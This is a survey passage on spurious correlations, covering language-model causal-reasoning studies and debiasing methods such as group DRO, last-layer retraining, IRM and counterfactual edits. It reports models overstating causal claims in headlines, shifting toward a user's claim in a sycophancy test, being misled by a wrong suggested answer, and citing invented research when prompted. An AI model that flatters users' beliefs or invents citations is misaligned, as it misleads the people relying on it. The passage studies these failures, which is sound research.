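Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a benchmark called Corr2Cause in which background knowledge doesn't help, because the variables are named only by letters. Each item describes a closed system of two to six variables, with none hidden, and lists which of them correlate and which are independent. The model has to judge whether a causal hypothesis, such as "A directly causes C", follows.

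The benchmark counts a hypothesis as valid only if it is true in every causal diagram that fits the statistics. If A and B both correlate with C but not with each other, both must cause C, so "A directly causes C" is valid. If all three correlate but A and B are independent among cases with the same C, the same hypothesis is invalid, because the statistics fit a chain from A through C to B, the reverse chain, or C causing both.

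None of the benchmark's two-variable hypotheses is valid, because no causal claim follows from the correlation between X and Y alone. A model therefore needs no calculation to answer these items correctly. The share of valid hypotheses rises to 3 per cent with three variables and 19 per cent with six, because additional variables rule out some causal diagrams. Real pairs of series are harder than the benchmark's larger items in one respect, because hidden variables may affect them.

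Jin and colleagues tested seventeen existing models and scored them with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's "valid" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of valid hypotheses that it accepts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The April 2023 version of GPT-4 had a precision of 20.9 per cent and a recall of 47.7 per cent, for an F1 of 29.1. The best F1 was 33.4, from BART MNLI, a much smaller model trained on language inference. Answering "valid" every time gives an F1 of 26.4, the same as one of the GPT-3 models. Answering "invalid" every time gives an F1 of zero but is right 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for GPT-4.

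These figures imply that GPT-4 accepted about 48 per cent of the valid hypotheses and 32 per cent of the invalid ones. It told them apart slightly better than chance but often accepted causal claims that did not follow. Prompts with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning did not change the overall result.

Training on the benchmark greatly raised the scores. RoBERTa-Large MNLI, another language-inference model, reached an F1 of 94.7 after training on about 200,000 items. Its score fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the hypotheses without changing their meaning, and to 67.9 when they instead renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y. The same renaming lowered GPT2-Large's score from 94.3 to 32.0. Neither change affects which hypotheses follow from the statistics, so the trained models had relied partly on wording and letters, much as other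 models rely on cues in their training data.

### Explanations written to order

Vigen's site has many fluent causal explanations for meaningless correlations, all written by language models. One page of *Spurious correlations* pairs the number of commercial pilots in Massachusetts with searches for "zombies" and claims that the increase in pilots "led to an unexpected rise in zombies". The spoof paper by Hernandez and colleagues suggests that Floridians are training to outrun the undead, and cites invented research as support, such as a study called "Athletic Engagement and Peculiar Internet Queries".

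None of this shows that a model believed in the links. Vigen's program finds the correlation first, and the model only has to write it up, not judge whether the link is real. On *spurious scholar*, Vigen says he "intentionally prompted the model to write papers that look real but sound silly". The papers do show that a model can produce an explanation for almost any pair of variables, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a real link.

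A better test gives the model a task it can complete without making the causal claim. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) asked three models to write news headlines for 100 abstracts about pairs from Vigen's site, apparently taken from the spoof papers. The prompt told the model to act as a journalist who writes compelling stories "while upholding journalistic honesty", and asked for a catchy headline. One abstract was about UFO sightings in Utah and the number of US patents.

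Three of the researchers sorted the headlines by hand into four types. A direct causal headline claims that one thing changes the other, as in "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power". A conditional causal headline adds a word of doubt, such as "may". A correlational headline mentions only a link between the two, and the fourth type makes no claim about the relationship.

GPT-4o-Mini wrote causal headlines of either kind for 35 per cent of the abstracts, and Gemini-1.5-Pro did so for 34 per cent. With 100 headlines, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the two rates are too close to tell apart. Claude-3.5-Sonnet had the lowest rate, close to the 22 per cent that an earlier study found for press releases written by people.

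A second version was meant to test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. The user told the model that a scientific experiment had uncovered an unexpected causal relationship. All three models wrote causal headlines more often, and GPT-4o-Mini's rate rose the most, by a reported 17 per cent (presumably percentage points). Claude-3.5-Sonnet's rate was still lower than the other two models' rates in the first version. Sycophancy could explain the increases, but so could a reasonable reliance on the user's account over the abstract, since a real experiment would be good evidence of a cause.

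In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024), Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues repeated the headline test with 1,000 abstracts and the same three models. When asked to write as a journalist, GPT-4o-Mini wrote causal headlines for 35.4 per cent of the abstracts, Gemini-1.5-Pro for 28.9 per cent and Claude-3.5-Sonnet for 17.5 per cent. When the models were asked to write as a senior researcher announcing the findings on a university website, the rates were 30.1, 30.9 and 12.9 per cent, in the same order.

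Some abstracts included a warning that correlation does not imply causation, while others used causal language. In the role of a journalist, Claude-3.5-Sonnet wrote correlational headlines for 85.7 per cent of the abstracts with the warning and 71.7 per cent of those with causal language. GPT-4o-Mini, by contrast, wrote slightly more causal headlines when the warning was present.

The comparison with people is loose. The press releases were about real studies, in which a causal reading is often plausible, whereas a writer should find it easy to avoid suggesting a causal link between UFOs and patents. On the other hand, the scoring depends only on a headline's wording. Few readers would take the headline about Fiji's wind power seriously, and a model can match the tone of a joke without mistaking it for science.

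### Drugs that make no difference

The illusion of causality is the tendency to judge that one thing causes another when the evidence shows no causal link. Psychologists often measure it by showing people a series of patients, some of whom took a drug and some of whom recovered. The relevant quantity is the contingency:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no drug})$$

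If 40 of 100 treated patients recover and 40 of 100 untreated patients do too, $\Delta P$ is zero, and the records are no evidence that the drug works. People often still rate the drug as somewhat effective.

Carro and colleagues adapted this test for the three models in their larger study. They generated 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patient records and intended every list to have a contingency of zero. The treatments ranged from invented drugs, such as "Batatrim" for "Lindsay Syndrome", to acupuncture and paracetamol. Each model had to rate the treatment by replying with only a number from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), where 50 meant "quite effective".

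They also wrote 100 prompts about superstitions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Each prompt included two testimonies. In one, the bad luck started before the supposed cause, and in the other, it had a more ordinary explanation. The model then rated how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause.

| Model | Average drug rating | Drug ratings of 0 | Average superstition rating | Superstition ratings of 0 |
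|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.2 | 0% | 57.0 | 1% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 43.5 | 12.1% | 27.3 | 3% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.8 | 28.5% | 13.7 | 8% |

GPT-4o-Mini's drug ratings are hard to defend. When 40 per cent of both treated and untreated patients recover, the best estimate of $\Delta P$ is zero, and such records give no reason to rate a drug well over halfway to "totally effective". A small set of records does leave room for some effect. With ten patients in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for $\Delta P$ runs from about −0.43 to 0.43, and with fifty in each group it narrows to between −0.19 and 0.19.

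The results for the other two models are less clear. Both gave the drug a median rating of 50, which could be a noncommittal answer in the middle of the scale. A rating cannot go below 0, so any random error raises the average. The models also had no chance to count the recoveries in writing before they answered, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step reasoning might have helped. Their description of how they generated the records is ambiguous, and on one reading, recovery was less common with the drug than without it, though 0 would still be the right rating.

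The records in this test are supposed to contain no correlation, so a model that gives a high rating has misread the data or ignored them. This is a different mistake from confusing correlation with causation. GPT-4o-Mini and Claude-3.5-Sonnet gave similar ratings for invented and established drugs, so familiarity with the treatments explains little of their error.

The superstition ratings are the weakest evidence. The question was how likely the outcome is given the supposed cause. People who break mirrors have bad luck about as often as anyone else, so a rating above 0 could be a sensible estimate of how common bad luck is.

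Claude-3.5-Sonnet was the most cautious with headlines, but Gemini-1.5-Pro gave the lowest ratings for drugs and superstitions. A good result on one of these tests therefore does not reliably predict how a model will do on another.

### Irrelevant numbers and wrong hints

A model may also be misled by irrelevant information in the question. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, studied this by adding one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each problem in Math500, a set of 500 maths problems. For example, a question about the values of a function also stated that $a = 7$ and $b = -5$, although neither letter appears in the function. Nearly every number matters in ordinary exercises, so using them all would work well in training but fail on these altered problems.

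Fu and colleagues measured the share of a model's accuracy that it lost:

$$\Delta\% = \frac{\text{accuracy on original problems} - \text{accuracy on altered problems}}{\text{accuracy on original problems}}$$

The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, was 39 per cent lower on the altered problems than on the originals. After 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, it was about 17 per cent lower. If a model solved 60 per cent of the original problems, a 39 per cent loss would mean it solved about 37 per cent of the altered ones, and a 17 per cent loss would mean about 50 per cent.

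Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. With the same base model and data, the distilled model did better on the original problems than the one trained with reinforcement learning, but worse on the altered ones. But reinforcement learning does not always make a model ignore irrelevant details. In the tool-use experiments, an agent trained with it learned to respond to a meaningless label with needless web searches.

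In another test, they added "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer, to the question. On nine-digit additions, this reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 99.8 to 82.6 per cent. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a newer model trained to reason at length, fell only from 99.6 to 97.8 per cent. On the other maths and logic tasks, the suggestion made no significant difference to either model.

Fu and colleagues also counted the tasks on which a model's answer depended on its written reasoning but not on the wrong suggestion. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the count rose from one of the six tasks to four during reinforcement learning, while the loss from irrelevant numbers shrank. Across two training runs, changes in the two measures had a correlation of −0.68 (p = 0.065). That p-value implies only eight data points, apparently including the two starting points, where both changes are zero by definition.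 Both measures drift during training, so, like search volumes and job counts, they could correlate without either affecting the other.

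## What can detect or remove a spurious correlation, and what does each method assume?

Methods for detecting or removing spurious correlations depend on information that ordinary training data lack. Some need labels that show where the correlation fails. Others need data collected under several different conditions, edited copies of examples, or a person to specify which parts of the input should matter.

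### Group labels

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced the Waterbirds benchmark, made by placing photographed birds on pictures of land or water. A model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the 4,795 training images.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
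| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The four group sizes come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). That paper swaps landbirds with waterbirds and land with water, so it gives 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, in assigning sizes to groups. They report 56 waterbirds on land.

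A rule that uses only the background gets 95 per cent of these images right but misclassifies every image in the two small groups. Worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, exposes such a rule. A ResNet-50 trained with ERM averaged 97.3 per cent on test images, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of the training images, so a 40 per cent error rate on them adds only about 0.5 percentage points to an average error rate that weights groups by their size.

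Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The training program keeps a weight for each group. After each example, it raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and multiplies the gradient step by the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence over the model.

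In the regression that predicts logisticians from freight and searches, suppose the searches track the logisticians in 90 per cent of years and vary independently in the rest. ERM gives freight a weight of 0.44 and the searches 0.63, and the average squared error is 0.24 in ordinary years and 2.20 in the exceptions. If someone labels the two kinds of year, group DRO gives freight a weight of 1 and the searches 0, because any weight on the searches would push the error in the exceptional years above 1.0. The error is then 1.0 in both kinds of year, which is about four times ERM's error in ordinary years.

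Group DRO at first did little for large neural networks. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so there is nothing to trade off between groups. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on the CelebA photographs was 41.1 per cent under both ERM and group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues then used a much stronger penalty on large weights, so that the networks could no longer fit every training image. On Waterbirds, ERM then fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare ones, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3 per cent, while group DRO reached 84.6 per cent.

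Small groups still had the largest gap between training and test accuracy, so the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4 per cent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 63.7 for ERM and 88.0 for giving rare groups more weight. Its average accuracy was 93.5 per cent, compared with 97.0 for ERM.

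Last-layer retraining needs far fewer group labels. The earlier layers of a classifier extract features, and the final layer weights them and adds them up. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that models rely on spurious features mostly because of those final weights. To check, they trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on ordinary test images but 94 per cent on images with a plain grey background. The network could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. Pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many birds, probably helped it recognise them.

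A developer starts with a network trained by ERM on all the data and discards its final layer. The developer then runs a small set of examples, with equal numbers from each group, through the remaining layers and fits a new final layer to the resulting features. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted this layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They also used a penalty on large weights that sets many of them to zero.

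The method was tested on four datasets, including MultiNLI and CivilComments. MultiNLI is a language-inference dataset in which words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not and grouped by which identities they mention.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
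| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Retraining the final layer cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers never extracted. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment in which networks used a handwritten digit and ignored the picture below it. When the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, a new final layer could use it even if the upper digit had predicted every training label. For cars and trucks, which are harder to recognise, retraining worked well only if the training data included some images whose upper digit did not predict the label.

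Higher worst-group accuracy also does not prove that a model has stopped using the cue. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied last-layer retraining to images of skin lesions, some of which show a patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell significantly. A model that just called more lesions malignant would produce the same pattern.

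### Missing or incomplete labels

Ye and colleagues call the availability of group labels during training a strong assumption. Someone has to suspect the cue, define the groups and label the examples. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when the labels leave out a group that matters. They prove that there is at least one group for which, if it is left out, group DRO either does no better than ERM on the remaining groups or may choose a model with a higher loss on the omitted group. This does not mean that every omission does harm.

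In tests on CivilComments, labels for a single identity still helped. When only the Black identity was labelled, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.7 per cent across all identities, compared with 48.0 per cent for ERM. When only the Muslim identity was labelled, it reached 63.3 per cent.

Last-layer retraining without group labels still reached 89.0 per cent on Waterbirds. On CivilComments it reached 64.4 per cent, barely above ERM's 63.2, and it did worse than ERM on MultiNLI.

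Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method, MARLA, that uses a model's own mistakes in place of group labels. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

$$e^{\gamma(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label. With $\gamma = 5$, an example with a $p$ of 0.1 counts about 70 times as much as one with a $p$ of 0.95. The method finds the directions in the network's internal values along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and learns a small correction along them. It reached 90.1 per cent on Waterbirds and 82.8 on CelebA, where last-layer retraining without labels reached 73.7.

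The method's developers produced these results, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The method assumes that low-confidence examples are exceptions to a spurious correlation, but mislabelled and unusually difficult examples produce low confidence too. It also cannot work on data that contain no exceptions.

### Several environments

An environment is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one period. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a way to use several of them in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features whose best use is the same in every environment. In the notation of *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), $\Phi$ turns an input into features, $w$ turns the features into a prediction, and $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

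$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

The condition means that no environment would benefit from a different $w$.

In the earlier freight example, $Y = X + N$ and $S = Y + M$, where $X$ is freight, $S$ is searches and $Y$ is logisticians. Suppose the noise $M$ has a variance of 0.25 in one city and 1 in another. The best weights on freight and searches are then 0.2 and 0.8 in the first city but 0.5 and 0.5 in the second, so using both fails the condition. Freight alone has a best weight of 1 in both cities, so IRM uses freight and drops searches.

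ERM on the pooled data gives freight a weight of 0.38 and searches a weight of 0.62. Its average squared error is 0.24 in the first city and 0.53 in the second, well below the 1.0 from freight alone. IRM predicts better only where the searches are much less reliable. In a third city where $M$ has a variance of 4, the pooled model's error is 1.66, while the error from freight alone is still 1.0.

The objective contains one optimisation inside another, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls this form generally infeasible. The practical version adds a penalty for each environment that would benefit from scaling the predictions $f$ up or down:

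$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

For the pooled model, this derivative is −0.28 in the first city and +0.28 in the second. The two values cancel when averaged, which is why ERM accepts the model, but their squares do not. For a model that uses freight alone, both derivatives are zero.

IRM fails if the environments are too similar. If $M$ had a variance of 0.25 in both cities, the weights 0.2 and 0.8 would be best in both, and IRM would keep the searches. It can also fail if the environments differ but are too few. Suppose two search terms each equal $Y$ plus independent noise. The noise variances are 0.25 and 1 in the first city, and 1 and 0.25 in the second. Neither term has a constant relation to $Y$, but their average equals $Y$ plus noise with a variance of 0.31 in both cities. IRM would therefore allow a model with weights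 of 0.24 on freight and 0.76 on this average, and would select it for its low error of 0.24. If both noise variances later rose to 4, the error would be 1.22.

Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their linear setting, IRM can select a model that uses spurious features unless there are more training environments than spurious features. They also showed that a nonlinear model can have almost zero penalty under the practical form of IRM during training, yet behave like an ERM model in an environment that differs enough from the training ones.

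*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares IRM and similar methods with ordinary training (ERM). Both researchers also co-wrote the IRM paper. Their testbed, DomainBed, includes seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. Carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the best methods across all the datasets. They argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, since a developer who has no data from the new environment cannot tune for it. Because the datasets cover many kinds of distribution shift, the result does not isolate the methods' effects on a single spurious cue.

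IRM still had mixed results in the 2026 comparison by Gourabathina and colleagues. With labels for one identity in CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 63.6 to 67.0 per cent, well above ERM's 48.0 and close to group DRO's. On hospital records of heart patients, IRM scored 89.9 per cent with one way of choosing settings and 44.8 with another, while ERM scored 93.3 and 91.1. The two tests also defined the groups differently, but ERM's score changed little, so most of IRM's fall probably came from the settings. So far, methods that use accurate group labels usually beat ERM on benchmarks with a known cue, but IRM has no comparable record on unknown kinds of shift.

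### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit tests whether a model relies on a suspected cue by changing only that cue, as in the tool-use experiments. This method assumes that someone knows which cue to test and can change it without changing anything else.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) describes a program that automates both steps for text. A language model first reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether a hypothesis contains a negation.

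The program then tests whether each pattern is associated with a label by calculating an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In MultiNLI, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. The program corrects for the number of patterns tested and keeps only those that pass the test again on a separate part of the data.

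Next it looks for signs that the trained model uses the pattern. It takes examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and checks whether the model predicts the associated label unusually often. For patterns that pass, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks that the label still holds. The effect of an edit is

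$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the label associated with the pattern. If $\Delta p$ is negative on average by more than a small threshold, and the result is statistically significant, the program counts the model as relying on the pattern.

On MultiNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical checks. BERT relied on nine of them, while RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern in which a premise with "always" or "every" is followed by a hypothesis with "never" or "no", even though its odds ratio was 10.

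The code for each pattern can also supply group labels for last-layer retraining. On CivilComments, retraining with these labels raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, about the same as the 70.1 per cent that Kirichenko and colleagues got with human labels. Groups based on single words that passed the same statistical checks gave 68.2 per cent. On language inference, retraining the last layer did not help, but a method that discounts whatever a separate model can predict from the cues alone worked better.

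The program found no evidence that BERT relied on any of the 13 patterns it could test in film reviews. Most were words that express a positive or negative opinion, and Ravuru and Srivastava argue that such words are part of the task, not spurious cues. The edit itself may also explain the result. Replacing "wonderful" with "superb" removes a particular word but keeps the sentiment, so a model that uses opinion words in general would hardly change its answer.

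Edits can also change features other than the cue, such as a sentence's length or style. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. The program often removes several patterns together, so the measured effect may exaggerate each pattern's influence. The program also cannot find cues that are hard to express as code, such as a writer's style.

### Inspecting the model

For images, removing small regions can show which parts a model uses. A vision transformer divides a picture into square patches and processes each as a unit called a token. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove one of an image's 196 tokens at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Transformers accept inputs of different lengths, so the researchers can leave a token out instead of covering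 its patch with a grey square, which could itself affect the model.

They then compare tokens inside a box that someone has drawn around the object with tokens outside it. If $\Delta_k$ is the fall in confidence from removing token $k$, the two measures are

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{average } \Delta_k \text{ outside the box}}{\text{average } \Delta_k \text{ inside the box}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest } \Delta_k \text{ outside}}{\text{largest } \Delta_k \text{ inside}}$$

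A value above 1 suggests that the model relies on something other than the object. For example, suppose removing a token lowers confidence by an average of 0.004 inside the box and 0.001 outside, but removing one token with a watermark lowers it by 0.12, compared with at most 0.03 for any token on the object. A-TSI is then 0.25, which looks harmless, but M-TSI is 4 because of the watermark.

On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that models with the same architecture but different training methods differed substantially in how much they relied on spurious cues. In some classes, several models relied strongly on watermarks or backgrounds in many images.

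The method assumes the box separates relevant from irrelevant features, so it misses a cue on the object itself, such as a tint. Removing one token at a time may also understate the effect of a cue that covers many tokens. For example, removing one patch of water from a Waterbirds picture leaves plenty elsewhere. The method should therefore work better for watermarks than for backgrounds.

Other interpretability tools look for meaningful features in a network's internal values. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper by Lee, Liu and colleagues (May 2026), argues that many of these tools are not yet reliable enough to diagnose and repair models. Changing one supposed feature often affects several behaviours, the same change does not work consistently on similar inputs, and different features can appear to explain the same behaviour.

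Sparse autoencoders represent a network's internal values as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The features depend on the data used to find them. In one case, a feature linked to refusing requests was found with chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

An interpretation can also have the same ambiguity as the training data. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that leads to a masculine Spanish word could stand for "doctor" or "male", since both readings fit every training example. Only examples that separate the two, such as a female doctor, could show which is right.

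Interpretability methods have had some success when experts choose the features in advance. Concept bottleneck models first predict expert-defined concepts, then base their answer on those predictions. Lee and colleagues cite a model of knee arthritis that improved significantly when experts corrected its concept predictions. But experts have to define and label the concepts, which seldom transfer to another task.

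### Dataset balancing

Balancing adds or removes examples until a cue no longer predicts the label. For example, one visual question-answering dataset pairs each question with two images that have different answers. Adversarial filtering deletes examples that an existing model finds easy.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this cannot remove every spurious correlation without also removing what a model should learn. They start with four phrases and their sentiment:

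| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misclassify "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would require "very good" to be negative as often as positive, and likewise for the other three phrases. A model could then learn nothing from the labels. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would have the same effect on a dataset of longer texts.

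They also argue that complete balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. People often leave out context, so a reader has to make default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions sometimes fail, but a model without them would understand ordinary language poorly.

One reply is that developers rarely need to remove every correlation. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can reduce some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. When the cue is known, the benefit can be large. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a network trained on a version of Waterbirds with no link between bird and background reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent for one trained on the usual version.

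Another reply is that a developer could balance a cue only where the input contains enough information to answer without it, and keep the default assumption elsewhere. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that a dataset can balance out a general fact, such as who is president, but keep it for a particular context, such as a given year. They would still prefer a model to recognise missing context and abstain or ask the user. Either approach requires judging when the context is sufficient.

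### Which methods would catch the zombies?

The model that predicts McDonald's revenue from searches for "zombies" has one input and eighteen yearly examples. In every year, searches and revenue were either both above average or both below it, so if the years are grouped by whether each was high or low, the groups that break the correlation are empty. Group DRO therefore has no counterexamples to give more weight, last-layer retraining has no balanced set to train on, and dataset balancing that cuts every group to the size of the smallest would leave no data. Someone would have to find years in which searches were high and revenue was low, or the reverse, and no one can collect more years on demand.

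IRM might detect that the link between zombie searches and revenue is spurious, given figures for several countries. If the best-fitting line rose steeply in one country and fell in another, the searches would fail IRM's condition, and the model would predict a constant. But fashions and economic booms often cross borders, so the same spurious link could appear in many countries. A real cause could also fail the test, because the same rise in searches might bring in more money in a large country than in a small one. Someone would have to put the figures on a comparable scale and justify the assumption that a causal effect would then be equal in every country.

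A counterfactual edit would show that the model relies on the searches. Raising the search volume by 40 points, with nothing else changed, raises the predicted revenue by about 4 billion dollars. But a model based on a real cause would respond the same way, so a person still has to judge that zombies are irrelevant. In the image method, the box around the object records this judgement. For yearly figures, the equivalent is a list of inputs that could plausibly affect revenue.

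Statistical checks could make the match look less impressive. Differencing removes much of the shared drift, and a correction for multiple comparisons accounts for Vigen's search if we know how many pairs he compared. Causal discovery would need far more than eighteen drifting values.

A language model could supply the missing judgement for a pair as odd as this one, as GPT-4 did for most of the pairs from Vigen's site. Once someone decides that the searches are irrelevant, the developer can delete them, but this raises the average squared error on the existing data from 1.9 to 7.2. In a model with thousands of search terms, deleting "zombies" may help little, because another term with the same rise and decline can take its place.
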